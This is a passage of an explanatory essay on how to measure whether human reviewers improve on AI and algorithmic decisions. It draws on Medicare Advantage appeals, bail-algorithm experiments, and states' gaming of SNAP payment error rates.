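| | Number | Second reviewer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted decision is wrong | 160 | 155 |
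| Accepted decision is right | 9,840 | 295 |
| Total | 10,000 | 450 |

About 4.5% of the accepted decisions will appear to be wrong, nearly three times the true share. Two-thirds of these apparent errors are the second reviewer's mistakes. If the agency treated every second review as correct, Desk B's correction rate would appear to be about 45% instead of 70%. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because the second reviewer would make mistakes at the same rate.

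If the agency knows how often second reviewers are wrong, it can adjust for this:

true share wrong = (apparent share − second reviewers' error rate) / (1 − 2 × second reviewers' error rate)

With the figures above, this is (4.5% − 3%) / 0.94, or 1.6%. But the result depends heavily on the assumed error rate of second reviewers. If the agency assumes 2%, it will estimate that 2.6% of accepted decisions are wrong, and if it assumes 4%, it will estimate 0.5%.

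A panel of three reduces the problem but triples the work. If three people decide each case independently and the majority wins, the panel will be wrong only about 0.3% of the time, and about 1.9% of accepted decisions will appear to be wrong.

Adjudication takes less reviewer time. A second reviewer decides each sampled case, and a third person settles only the disagreements, without knowing who made which decision. Here only 4.5% of the sampled cases would need an adjudicator. If adjudicators are also wrong 3% of the time, independently of the second reviewers, about 1.6% of accepted decisions will appear wrong, which is close to the true rate.

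Both remedies depend on people making different mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Second reviewers with the same training could likewise miss the same errors as the first reviewers. If they missed half of the wrong decisions, those cases would never reach the adjudicator, and the estimate would fall from 1.6% to about 0.9%. The agency should therefore also send the adjudicator a random sample of cases on which everyone agreed, and include specialists or people from other offices among the second reviewers.

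### When experts reasonably disagree

Reviewers can disagree without either being mistaken. Suppose a claimant's boyfriend stays with her four nights a week, and the rules pay less to people who live with a partner. Five experienced caseworkers who know all the facts might split three to two on whether the couple live together. Counting the minority's answer as an error would make the measurement look more certain than it is, and a different panel might reverse the result.

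The agency could instead count a decision as wrong only if, say, at least four of the five caseworkers reject it, and report closer cases separately. Suppose 400 of the AI's 500 apparent errors are clear by this rule and the other 100 are contested, with only three caseworkers rejecting the decision. If Desk B changes 320 of the clear errors and 30 of the contested ones to the panel's preferred answer, its correction rate is 80% for clear errors and 70% for all 500. The agency should publish both figures and set the four-out-of-five rule before it sees the results, so that a desk can't dismiss its mistakes as matters of opinion.

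If reviewers repeatedly disagree over the same question, the rule may be unclear, and adding more reviewers can't fix that. Ghanem argues that only the people who own a requirement are entitled to decide what it should mean. In this case, whoever is responsible for the benefit rules would have to say how many nights a week count as living together, or accept that caseworkers will give different answers.

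## Appeals, later outcomes and controlled experiments

Some evidence about errors arrives only after reviewers have finished, for example when a claimant wins an appeal or a borrower stops repaying a loan that a reviewer approved. An agency can collect this evidence without planting errors or deciding cases again, but the evidence covers only some cases, and those cases are rarely typical.

### What appeals show

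A successful appeal suggests that a decision was wrong and that review didn't fix it. Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the health cover that the US government funds for older and some disabled people. Many expensive treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. Insurers use AI to assess some requests, but the published figures don't separate these from the rest.

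Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

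It would be easy to conclude that about 80% of all denials were wrong. But out of every 1,000 denials, only 115 led to an appeal. The insurers overturned 93 of these and upheld 22, and nobody appealed the other 885. Suppose that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right. Then:

share of denials that were wrong = a × v + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of denials appealed, v is the share of appeals that succeed, and u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Nobody knows u. If it is zero, 9.3% of all denials were wrong, and if it is 100%, 97.8% were. The overall share is 80.7% only if the people who didn't appeal had cases as strong as those of the people who did. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some very sick patients may not have the energy, or a doctor willing to do the paperwork.

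The bounds also help compare types of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the office's figures for two other kinds of care after a hospital stay.

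| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Appeals about nursing facilities succeeded more than two and a half times as often as those about long-term care hospitals. But insurers overturned only a slightly larger share of all denials for nursing facilities (17%) than for long-term care hospitals (13%).

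Even the lower bounds assume that every overturned denial was an error. If a doctor left out a document and supplied it on appeal, the insurer was right to deny the original request. KFF also points out that an insurer may give in because an upheld denial goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's public rating.

More recent figures are less informative. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. It doesn't give the share of denials that were appealed, because insurers don't have to publish it, so nobody can calculate bounds. The new figure also covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% doesn't show that insurers became more accurate or less generous.

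Researchers can learn about unappealed denials by examining a random sample of all denials. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a sample of 250 requests denied by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts checked the eligible cases against Medicare's rules, and doctors examined those that depended on medical need. The office estimated that 13% of the denied requests met the rules and would probably have been approved under ordinary Medicare. An earlier report by the office found that insurers overturned about 75% of appealed denials.

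The 13% is also an estimate, and it may be too low. A panel of three had to agree when a doctor thought the care was necessary, but usually did not review the case when a doctor sided with the insurer. The estimate could also be too high, because the insurers may have been entitled to apply some of the stricter criteria that led to these denials.

In 2018, insurers denied 1.5 million requests and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of the denials were wrong, appeals corrected fewer than half of the roughly 195,000 errors.

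A benefits agency using appeals to judge its reviewers must also look up the AI's original decision. When a claimant successfully appeals a refusal, the reviewer may have either missed the AI's error or changed a correct award into a wrong refusal. Claimants rarely appeal when they are given too much money, so the agency can learn very little about wrong awards from appeals.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

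Suppose a lender's AI recommends granting 1,000 loans. A reviewer approves 900 of them and refuses 100, and 45 of the 900 borrowers default. The lender cannot know how many of the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted, because they never got the money.

The selective labels problem is that the true outcome is seen only for cases decided one way. A blind second review doesn't solve it, because even a careful reviewer can't tell from a loan application whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

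Here are two possibilities that fit the lender's records equally well:

| | Reviewer spots risky loans | Reviewer refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among the 100 refused, if granted | 40 | 5 |
| Defaults if the AI had decided alone | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Defaults the lender sees | 45 of 900 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |

If the lender credits reviewers for every default they avoid, a reviewer who refuses everyone will score highest, and the one who refuses at random will look better than he is. He avoided five defaults but also turned away 95 people who would have repaid.

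The lender could instead estimate the AI's performance from the 900 loans it can observe, but this would understate the skilled reviewer's contribution. She has already removed the worst loans from that set, so the AI would appear to have a default rate of 5%, the same as the rate with review, and she would seem to add nothing.

The lender could find out by granting a random sample of the loans that reviewers refuse. This costs money, and borrowers who default suffer as well. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants it considers dangerous just to see what they do.

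### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Researchers can learn something about the missing outcomes if a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random. Every judge then gets a similar mix of defendants, so many of the people a strict judge detains resemble people a lenient judge releases.

Suppose some judges release 80% of defendants, and 14% of those released miss a court date or get arrested again. For judges who release 90%, the figure is 15%. A straight line through these points predicts 16% for a judge who releases everyone. This estimates the rate for all defendants, including those the real judges detained.

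This assumes that the assignment is close to random, so that lenient judges don't get safer defendants, and that the trend continues to 100%. If the last tenth of defendants are much more dangerous than the rest, the true figure will be above 16%.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used this method to test whether judges improve on a risk algorithm. The study covered 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended releasing or detaining them. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

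A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she wants to release more people. To isolate the first reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested.

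The share of released defendants who got into trouble was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. The judges released 83% of defendants, so in every 100 cases they released about two more people who got into trouble than the algorithm would have. Because the number of releases is fixed, they also detained about two more people who would have stayed out of trouble, making roughly four extra wrong decisions per 100 cases.

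About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They didn't override it significantly more or less often than their colleagues, so a court couldn't have identified them from override rates. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

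The comparison with the algorithm is fairly robust. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the economists extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. But some extrapolation is essential. Without using the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The claim that most judges were worse than random is weaker. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have got into trouble if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

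The judges also usually decided from a short report before the hearing, so they had little information that the algorithm lacked. A benefits reviewer who phones an employer can get such information, and so has a better chance of improving on the AI. Since all the judges saw the algorithm's advice, the study can't show how well they would have decided without it.

### Randomising the AI's advice

Another approach is to let a person decide every case but randomise whether they see the AI's advice. Imai, Jiang and colleagues did this with judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. Their paper, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), calls the trial the first real-world field experiment of its kind. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

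The judge chose between releasing a defendant on a signature and requiring cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to go free. In a random half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation and scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple risk algorithm based on age and criminal history. The defendants didn't know whether the judge had seen this information.

Selective labels are still a problem here, because nobody knows how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved without it. But random assignment makes it possible to measure the change in errors without knowing the total. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group:

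| | Judge doesn't see the advice | Judge sees the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and not arrested again | 600 | 620 |
| Released and arrested again | 150 | 160 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 220 |

Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge with advice released 20 more of them, so 20 fewer had bail imposed unnecessarily, however many there were in total. The judge with advice also released 10 more people who were arrested again, so the advice prevented a net 10 errors.

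In the real trial, the PSA's advice made no significant difference to the judge's error rate, whether Ben-Michael and colleagues counted missed court dates, new arrests or new arrests for violence. But the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation more often after seeing it, in 75.5% of cases compared with 69.9% otherwise. A court that measured only agreement would have noticed this influence but missed the lack of any measurable gain in accuracy.

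One possible reason is that advice changes who gets the blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that judges worry less about making a mistake if an algorithm recommended the decision.

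Measuring a human overseer's value requires a different comparison, between the judge and the algorithm acting alone. The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate bounds on the difference. They still found that the PSA alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge did. When they counted violent arrests, the judge did better as long as one unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as one wrong release. Below that ratio, they couldn't determine which did better.

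This result is in the opposite direction from that of Angelova and colleagues, but the two studies covered different places and algorithms and made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin comparison did not, and the PSA did badly there partly because it recommended bail more often than the judge imposed it. A less strict threshold might have improved its performance.

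The Wisconsin results are also provisional, because they cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. The method assumes that seeing the PSA in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. A judge who learned from the PSA which defendants tend to be risky might use that knowledge in every case, which would hide some of its benefit.

The definition of a correct decision is debatable too. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the defendant would have been arrested again after being released without it. But Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that bail prevents nothing when someone would be arrested again either way, and that it might make other people more likely to offend. Scoring decisions by what would happen under each option is fairer, but it requires stronger assumptions because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person.

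Imai and colleagues apply this idea to a larger trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases. The judges there were stricter than the recommendations. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of cases when they couldn't see the recommendation, and in 46.1% when they could. The judges decided from written files, and the researchers obtained everything the judges had seen. Researchers can therefore also address selective labels by comparing defendants with similar files who received different decisions. This works only if nothing outside the file influenced the judge.

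### A fault that produced wrong scores

Some of the best evidence in favour of human review comes from child-welfare screeners, who use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which calls to a child-abuse hotline need an investigation. A software fault caused the system to show some screeners the wrong score, and in 2020 De-Arteaga and colleagues used this accident as a natural experiment.

The fault worked like an accidental set of planted errors, because the researchers could later work out what each score should have been, but the screeners didn't know which scores were wrong. In a later paper on the fault, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that screeners' decisions moved closer to the algorithm's assessments after the algorithm was introduced, but that screeners were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. They were particularly good at not ignoring calls because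 of a mistakenly low score.

The screeners rejected wrong scores more often than right ones, which wouldn't have happened if they had been overriding at random. They must have used other information, perhaps from the call itself. But a wrong score can still lead to the right decision, for example when the score is too high but the child does need help. The fault therefore shows that people can notice an algorithm's mistakes, but not how many children were better off as a result, because nobody can see what would have happened to every child under the opposite decision.

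### Withholding review at random

The most direct test of human review would be to withhold it from a random group of people and compare the results, but this is sometimes illegal. Imai and colleagues note that the US Constitution requires an independent judicial review soon after police arrest someone without a warrant, so the Utah trial could randomise the algorithm's advice but not the judge's review. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR could prevent an agency from leaving a benefit refusal entirely to an AI, unless an exception applies.

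Where it is legal, withholding review is easiest to defend when there is real doubt about whether review helps. Desk A introduced more errors than it corrected, so people would have been better off on average without its review. Withholding review is much harder to defend at Desk B, where the agency would knowingly leave some families without their rent money. The agency should at least keep the right to appeal, exclude decisions that could do serious or irreversible harm, and stop the experiment early if the unreviewed group does clearly worse.

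In many cases, the right answer can be found in the file, so the agency can use a blind second review to measure both the correction rate and the false reversal rate while still giving everyone a review. An experiment is useful mainly for effects that can't be determined from the file, such as whether a two-day delay leads to more evictions.

A phased introduction can replace random withholding when review is new and the agency doesn't yet have the staff to provide it everywhere. Suppose it has 20 offices and can hire reviewers for only ten by January. It can choose those ten at random and compare them with the other ten until those start in July. The study adds no delay, since half the offices would have had to wait anyway.

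The lottery matters because if the agency instead starts with the offices that have the most enthusiastic managers, it has to assume that all the offices would have changed in the same way without reviewers. The agency also needs a fair number of offices, because with only two, any difference could come from one of them getting harder cases. This method isn't available once every office has reviewers, unless the agency removes some.

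If reviewers see only some of the AI's decisions, the agency can give a random sample of the others an extra review. In the earlier confidence-threshold example, reviewers saw the 2,000 most doubtful decisions, and 80 of the remaining 8,000 were wrong. Reviewing 400 of those 8,000 at random would take about 100 hours and find about four errors. That is too few to measure how well reviewers correct such errors, but enough for the agency to conclude that the error rate among the 8,000 is probably nearer 1% than 5%. No one loses a review because of the extra ones, but they can't show whether the agency's existing reviews of doubtful cases help.

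## How outcome measures fail and how to make them harder to game

A correction rate is harder to fake than a response time, because someone other than the reviewer has to decide whether each decision was right. But that person's employer, workload and colleagues can influence their judgment. Once money or reputations depend on the result, people can game a correction rate too, often without recording anything false.

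### Gaming each measure

Planted errors stop working as a test when reviewers can recognise them as planted. Suppose the agency invents claimants for its planted files but gives half of them no phone number, and reviewers notice. Desk A will then catch all the errors in those files and its usual 10% of the rest, for a score of 55%, while still catching only 10% of the errors in real claimants' files. Managers can also raise the score by planting only errors that are easy to see.

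Second reviewers may side with the colleagues they are checking, especially if the two will swap roles next month. Desk B corrects 350 errors and misses 150. If second reviewers let half of the missed errors pass, the desk will appear to have missed only 75 and corrected 82% instead of 70%.

An agency can reduce the number of successful appeals by making it hard to appeal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, 60 claimants appeal and 50 win. The agency then demands a paper form within ten days, so only 20 appeal and 17 win. The share of refusals overturned falls from 5% to 1.7%, although 100 refusals are still wrong.

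A desk can also raise its reported correction rate by keeping hard cases out of the sample. Half of Desk B's 500 errors might be mismatched birth dates, of which it corrects 95%, and the other half wrong incomes, of which it corrects 45%. If the desk closes its income files too late for the monthly sample, it will report a correction rate of 95% instead of 70%.

Finally, an agency can define "error" narrowly. If it counts a decision as wrong only when someone broke a written rule, a reviewer who relies on an old payslip has made no error unless a rule required a newer one.

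These examples are invented, but several of the methods have close counterparts in the main American food-aid programme, where states measured their own mistakes for decades.

### How SNAP counts its errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food. State agencies decide who is eligible and how much each household gets, while the federal government has historically paid for all the benefits. The federal government requires states to recheck a sample of cases to find out how accurately they spend its money.

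Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, describes the procedure. Each month, a state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and work out what each one should have received. Federal staff then check some of these cases themselves, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses both sets of results to calculate the official figure:

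payment error rate = (dollars overpaid + dollars underpaid) / total dollars of benefits

This is the error rate after review, measured in dollars. Caseworkers make the original decisions instead of an AI, but the measurement problem is the same as at the benefits agency. The people who recheck the cases can see the original decisions, and they work for the state whose mistakes they are counting.

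Small errors don't count toward the SNAP error rate. USDA raised the threshold from $25 to $50 in 2012, so a household underpaid by $40 no longer counted as an error, even though it was still underpaid. The threshold was $38 in fiscal year 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*, and $56 in 2024. Ignoring trivial errors is reasonable, but comparing rates from different years requires checking the threshold.

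The payment error rate also leaves out everyone whom a state wrongly refused, because the sample contains only households that receive benefits. USDA published a separate "negative error rate" for wrongful refusals and terminations. In fiscal year 2011 it was 8.3%, while the payment error rate was 3.8%, the lowest in the programme's history at the time. (The two can't be added together, since one is a share of cases and the other a share of dollars.)

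### How states made errors disappear

The national payment error rate fell for seven straight years, reaching 3.2% in fiscal year 2013. Auditors from USDA's Inspector General examined eight states between March 2013 and January 2015. In all eight, they found that consultants or special committees had worked to reduce or remove errors before the state reported them.

The consultants trained quality-control staff not to accept an error until they had explored "every opportunity to arrive at a correct case disposition", and paid little attention to the caseworkers who made the mistakes. In one case, a household had received too much because its income was higher than it had reported. Against federal policy, staff then helped the household identify prescription costs it had never mentioned, which would justify a larger benefit and offset the error. In another case, staff looked at extra payslips,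 hoping to lower the household's average income, and cut the error from $91 to $74.

The prescription costs may have been real, and a longer average may be more accurate. The bias comes from looking for such things only when they help. Suppose ten households each have an error of $60, and extra payslips would raise the error by $20 for five of them and lower it by $20 for the other five. If staff use the extra payslips for everyone, the total stays at $600. If they use them only where the error shrinks, the total falls to $500. With a $50 threshold, the five errors that are now $40 disappear as well, and the state reports $300. (With the threshold and even-handed treatment, it would report $400.)

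Two states gave the auditors notes on what their staff did. Staff tried to reduce errors in 23 of 103 cases and succeeded in 13, which lowered one state's reported rate from 3.86% to 3.45%. A committee in what appears to be the same state then reviewed 53 error cases and reduced or removed the errors in 16, which lowered the rate to 2.91%. Together, these changes cut the reported rate by about a quarter, but payments were no more accurate.

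In the seven states that hired consultants, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% from the year before hiring to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. USDA's Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, objected that the auditors had ignored other possible causes. The auditors replied that they had found no evidence that training or better computer systems explained such sudden drops, and that adjusting for the national trend only reduced the average drop to 52%. Still, a state may be most likely to hire a consultant after an unusually bad year, when its rate would probably have fallen anyway. The case notes are solid evidence that staff removed errors from the count, but the 55% is only a rough guide to how much this lowered the reported rate.

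The states had strong incentives to do this. Since 2004, the federal government had paid them more than $220 million in bonuses for low or improving error rates and charged them almost $27 million in penalties. Four of the seven states received bonuses totalling over $15 million soon after hiring a consultant. Officials in two states said they had needed a consultant to keep up with other states, and one state's SNAP director called the bias "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money". Bevan and Hood describe such a process as a kind of Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good.

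### Two years without a national rate

In 2014, USDA began its own review of all 53 state agencies (including those of Washington, D.C., Guam and the Virgin Islands) and found problems with the data in 42 of them. As a result, it couldn't calculate a national rate for fiscal year 2015, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*, and published rates for only the other 11 agencies. USDA told the states in a memo, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2016 Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Payment Error Rate* (2017), that there would be no national rate for 2016 either.

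When the national rate returned, it was 6.3% for 2017, compared with 3.66% for 2014. USDA attributed the "apparent increase" to better measurement, according to FERN's *USDA says SNAP error rate is higher than previously reported*. The rate for 2018 was 6.8% (USDA, 2019). If the true rate was the same in 2014 as in 2017, the official 2014 figure missed about 40% of the errors, but this is a guess because nobody has a reliable figure for 2014. USDA says it has since trained staff, updated its manuals and added controls to stop the problems from recurring.

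The government also took legal action over false claims for bonuses. A USDA Office of Inspector General (2021) notice about Wisconsin's settlement describes some of the alleged methods, which included giving error cases extra scrutiny to overturn the error or drop the case, and leaving verifying information out of the documents staff sent to USDA. Leaving out information is particularly damaging because federal staff rely on those documents to check the state's work.

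Tennessee's 2021 settlement was the ninth, and the eighth with a state agency. The Justice Department's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability* describes the other settlement, which was with a consultant, Julie Osnes, and her company. The settlements recovered more than $67 million in total, according to the department's *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million*. They resolved allegations without any finding of liability, so the audit is better evidence of what happened.

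### Much larger penalties

Congress raised the stakes in 2025. From October 2027, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026) gives the scale:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Under 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
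| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments (USDA (2026)). APHSA, an association of state human-services agencies, calculates that 36 states and territories may have to start paying in the first year. Of the others, ten had rates under 6% and seven will get a delay.

Under this scale, a state that issues $2 billion of benefits a year pays nothing at an error rate of 5.9% and $100 million at 6.1%. Removing a few errors from the sample could therefore be worth far more now than the largest bonus that the auditors linked to consultants, which was $6.2 million, for Texas.

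The seven delays go to states whose 2025 rates were 13.33% or higher. A $2 billion state with a 2025 rate of 13.4% owes nothing in the first year, while one with a rate of 13.2% owes $300 million unless its 2026 rate is under 10%. Each rate is estimated from a sample, so chance alone could put a state on either side of a cutoff.

The penalties may still change. A Senate committee has approved a one-year delay that the House bill doesn't include, and on 3 December 2026 the governors and eight other organisations asked Congress for a delay, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties* (2026).

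A strong incentive doesn't prove that any state is gaming its error rate now. States can also lower the rate honestly by having experienced staff check cases and correct mistakes before benefits go out.

### Simulating AI-assisted review

Chohlas-Wood's November 2026 simulation tests how much these early checks could achieve. It uses real SNAP records from 2024 to compare three ways of choosing what to check. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest ones for errors. In the second, an AI reads each file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The third combines the two.

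In the main version, the AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When reviewers search part of a case without a flag, they succeed only 50% of the time. Of the 27 states (including Washington, D.C.) that start at or above 6%, the combined method brings 26 below 6%, risk scores alone bring 25, and AI flags alone bring 19. In states where both the combined method and risk scores alone get below 6%, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

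The results depend on the reviewers as well as the AI:

| Assumption | States below 6%, flags alone | States below 6%, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| AI flags 100% of visible errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |

With flags alone, failing to flag an error is as harmful as failing to correct a flagged one. The method flags 80% of the visible errors and corrects 80% of those, so it corrects 64% overall. Lowering either rate to 60% reduces this to 48%. In the combined method, a failed correction is worse, because a case with no flags can still get an ordinary check later, but nobody searches a flagged case again after dealing with its flags.

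If reviewers succeed in 80% of ordinary checks instead of 50%, risk scores alone get all 27 states below 6%, and their typical cost falls from 7 to 2.8 times that of the combined method. Much of the AI's advantage therefore comes from assuming that people are much better at confirming a specific error than at finding one themselves.

All these correction rates are assumptions, and nobody has yet shown how well AI can flag SNAP errors. The simulation also leaves out correct payments that reviewers change to wrong ones, and it doesn't estimate the effect on wrongful refusals. A state could lower its payment error rate while wrongly refusing more people.

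### Safeguards and what they cost

An agency should draw its sample at random after the decisions are final, so that nobody can take special care with the files that will be checked. By then, some of the errors it finds will already have hurt people. The method also takes a lot of work, since even a rough estimate requires about 1,600 re-reviews when the error rate is 5%.

SNAP's sample was random, but bias came in afterwards. The agency should therefore treat apparent errors and apparently correct decisions alike, and account for every case it drops. Suppose it samples 1,000 decisions, finds 50 wrong and drops 100 that it can't check. It could report an error rate of 5.6% (50 out of 900), but the true rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. If it has to publish that range, dropping an awkward case no longer makes the desk look better.

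Independent reviewers would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. A National Academy panel recommended in 1987 that federal staff carry out all of SNAP's quality-control reviews. In 2015 the inspector general recommended a similar change if its benefits justified the cost, and suggested that a third party could also do the work. But outsiders would have to learn each state's rules, and the state might lose staff who know where its mistakes come from.

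Federal staff may not be neutral either. Low error rates made the whole programme look well run, and in ten years the Food and Nutrition Service had fully reviewed quality control in only three of the eight states. From 2027, the federal government will instead save money whenever a state's error rate goes over 6%. A body that gains nothing from a high or a low figure would be a safer auditor. Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic checks on English hospitals' data an "audit hole", and recommend a new approach to auditing, similar to the "Office of Performance Data" that Robert Behn proposed.

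Bevan and Hood's other main remedy is unpredictability, because they argue that targets almost invite gaming when everyone knows exactly what will be measured and how. They want people to know the procedure in advance but see the details only afterwards. Drivers, for example, may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are working. An agency could announce that 2% of files contain planted errors, change the kinds of error every month, and publish the old ones. It would have to keep writing new cases, and some reviewers would resent the tests. Keeping the standard itself secret would be unfair, since reviewers need to know what counts as a good decision.

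The case of Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients, shows the danger of a predictable test. A later analysis concluded that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the threshold, he would have kept the number of deaths below it, while many innocent doctors would have come under suspicion.

They therefore also recommend random visits and more face-to-face scrutiny. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip from staff. The SNAP case supports this, because employees in several states reported concerns about the consultants. But visits are expensive and people can deceive visitors too, so visits can't replace data.

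Reporting speed and correction together makes it harder to sacrifice one for the other. If Desk A reported that it reviews 98% of cases within two minutes, it would also have to report that it leaves 545 errors where the AI alone would leave 500. However, the agency knows every evening how fast the desk was that day, while a correction rate may take months, so managers may keep reacting to the number they see most often.

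The agency should also publish a balancing figure for cases that leave the queue without a review, calculated the way unreported removals from NHS waiting lists are. If a desk starts the month with 600 cases, receives 6,000, reviews 5,700 and ends with 500, then 400 have left without a review. This takes little work because the software already records the numbers. But it leaves out decisions that the AI never sent to the desk, so the agency should publish the total number of AI decisions too.

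The last safeguard is to use results to investigate problems before using them to set rewards. If a desk's correction rate drops, the agency first checks whether the cases got harder or the workload grew, and only later considers bonuses. Staff then have less to lose by reporting a bad result, but they may also have less reason to improve. England's harsh ratings caused gaming, but they were also followed by shorter waits than its neighbours achieved with gentler methods. One compromise is to base payments only on figures that an independent body has checked, and to change the payment gradually instead of suddenly at 6%.

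Bevan and Hood expected their remedies to reduce gaming but not eliminate it. They hadn't tested the remedies, and based their case on Soviet history and their analysis of how institutions behave.

### Does the override exist, or does it work?

A regulator checking whether an organisation complies with the EU's human oversight rules faces a similar choice between evidence that is easy to collect and good evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, compares two approaches.

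An auditor using a checklist confirms, for example, that reviewers have been told people tend to trust AI too much, that they have had adequate training, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, researchers watch people oversee the system for a set time and record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the AI correctly.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into specific checks, which are either controls that examine processes and documents or tests that measure how a system behaves. All seven checks for human agency and oversight are controls. One confirms that a person can take control of the system at any time, and another confirms that logs record the system's actions. By contrast, the checks for technical robustness include several tests, such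 as deliberately attacking the system to find its weaknesses.

Desk A would easily pass the override check, although its reviewers do more harm than good. The check is still worth doing, because reviewers who can't override the AI can't correct its errors. Buscemi and colleagues present their mapping as a reusable, non-exhaustive reference. But an organisation that passed all seven checks would know very little about its correction rate.

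Langer, Lazar and Baum note that empirical tests require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that the results may not apply to a different system or group of reviewers. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. But without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible. The researchers suggest combining approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear result.

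A modest test might take less work than this suggests. Estimating a correction rate to within about 10 percentage points takes 81 planted errors, which reviewers would spend roughly 20 hours on at 15 minutes per file. The agency would have to spread these errors over about 4,000 files to keep them at 2% of the queue. It would also need files with decisions it knows are right, to measure the false reversal rate. The test wouldn't settle what counts as an error when the question is whether a decision was fair.
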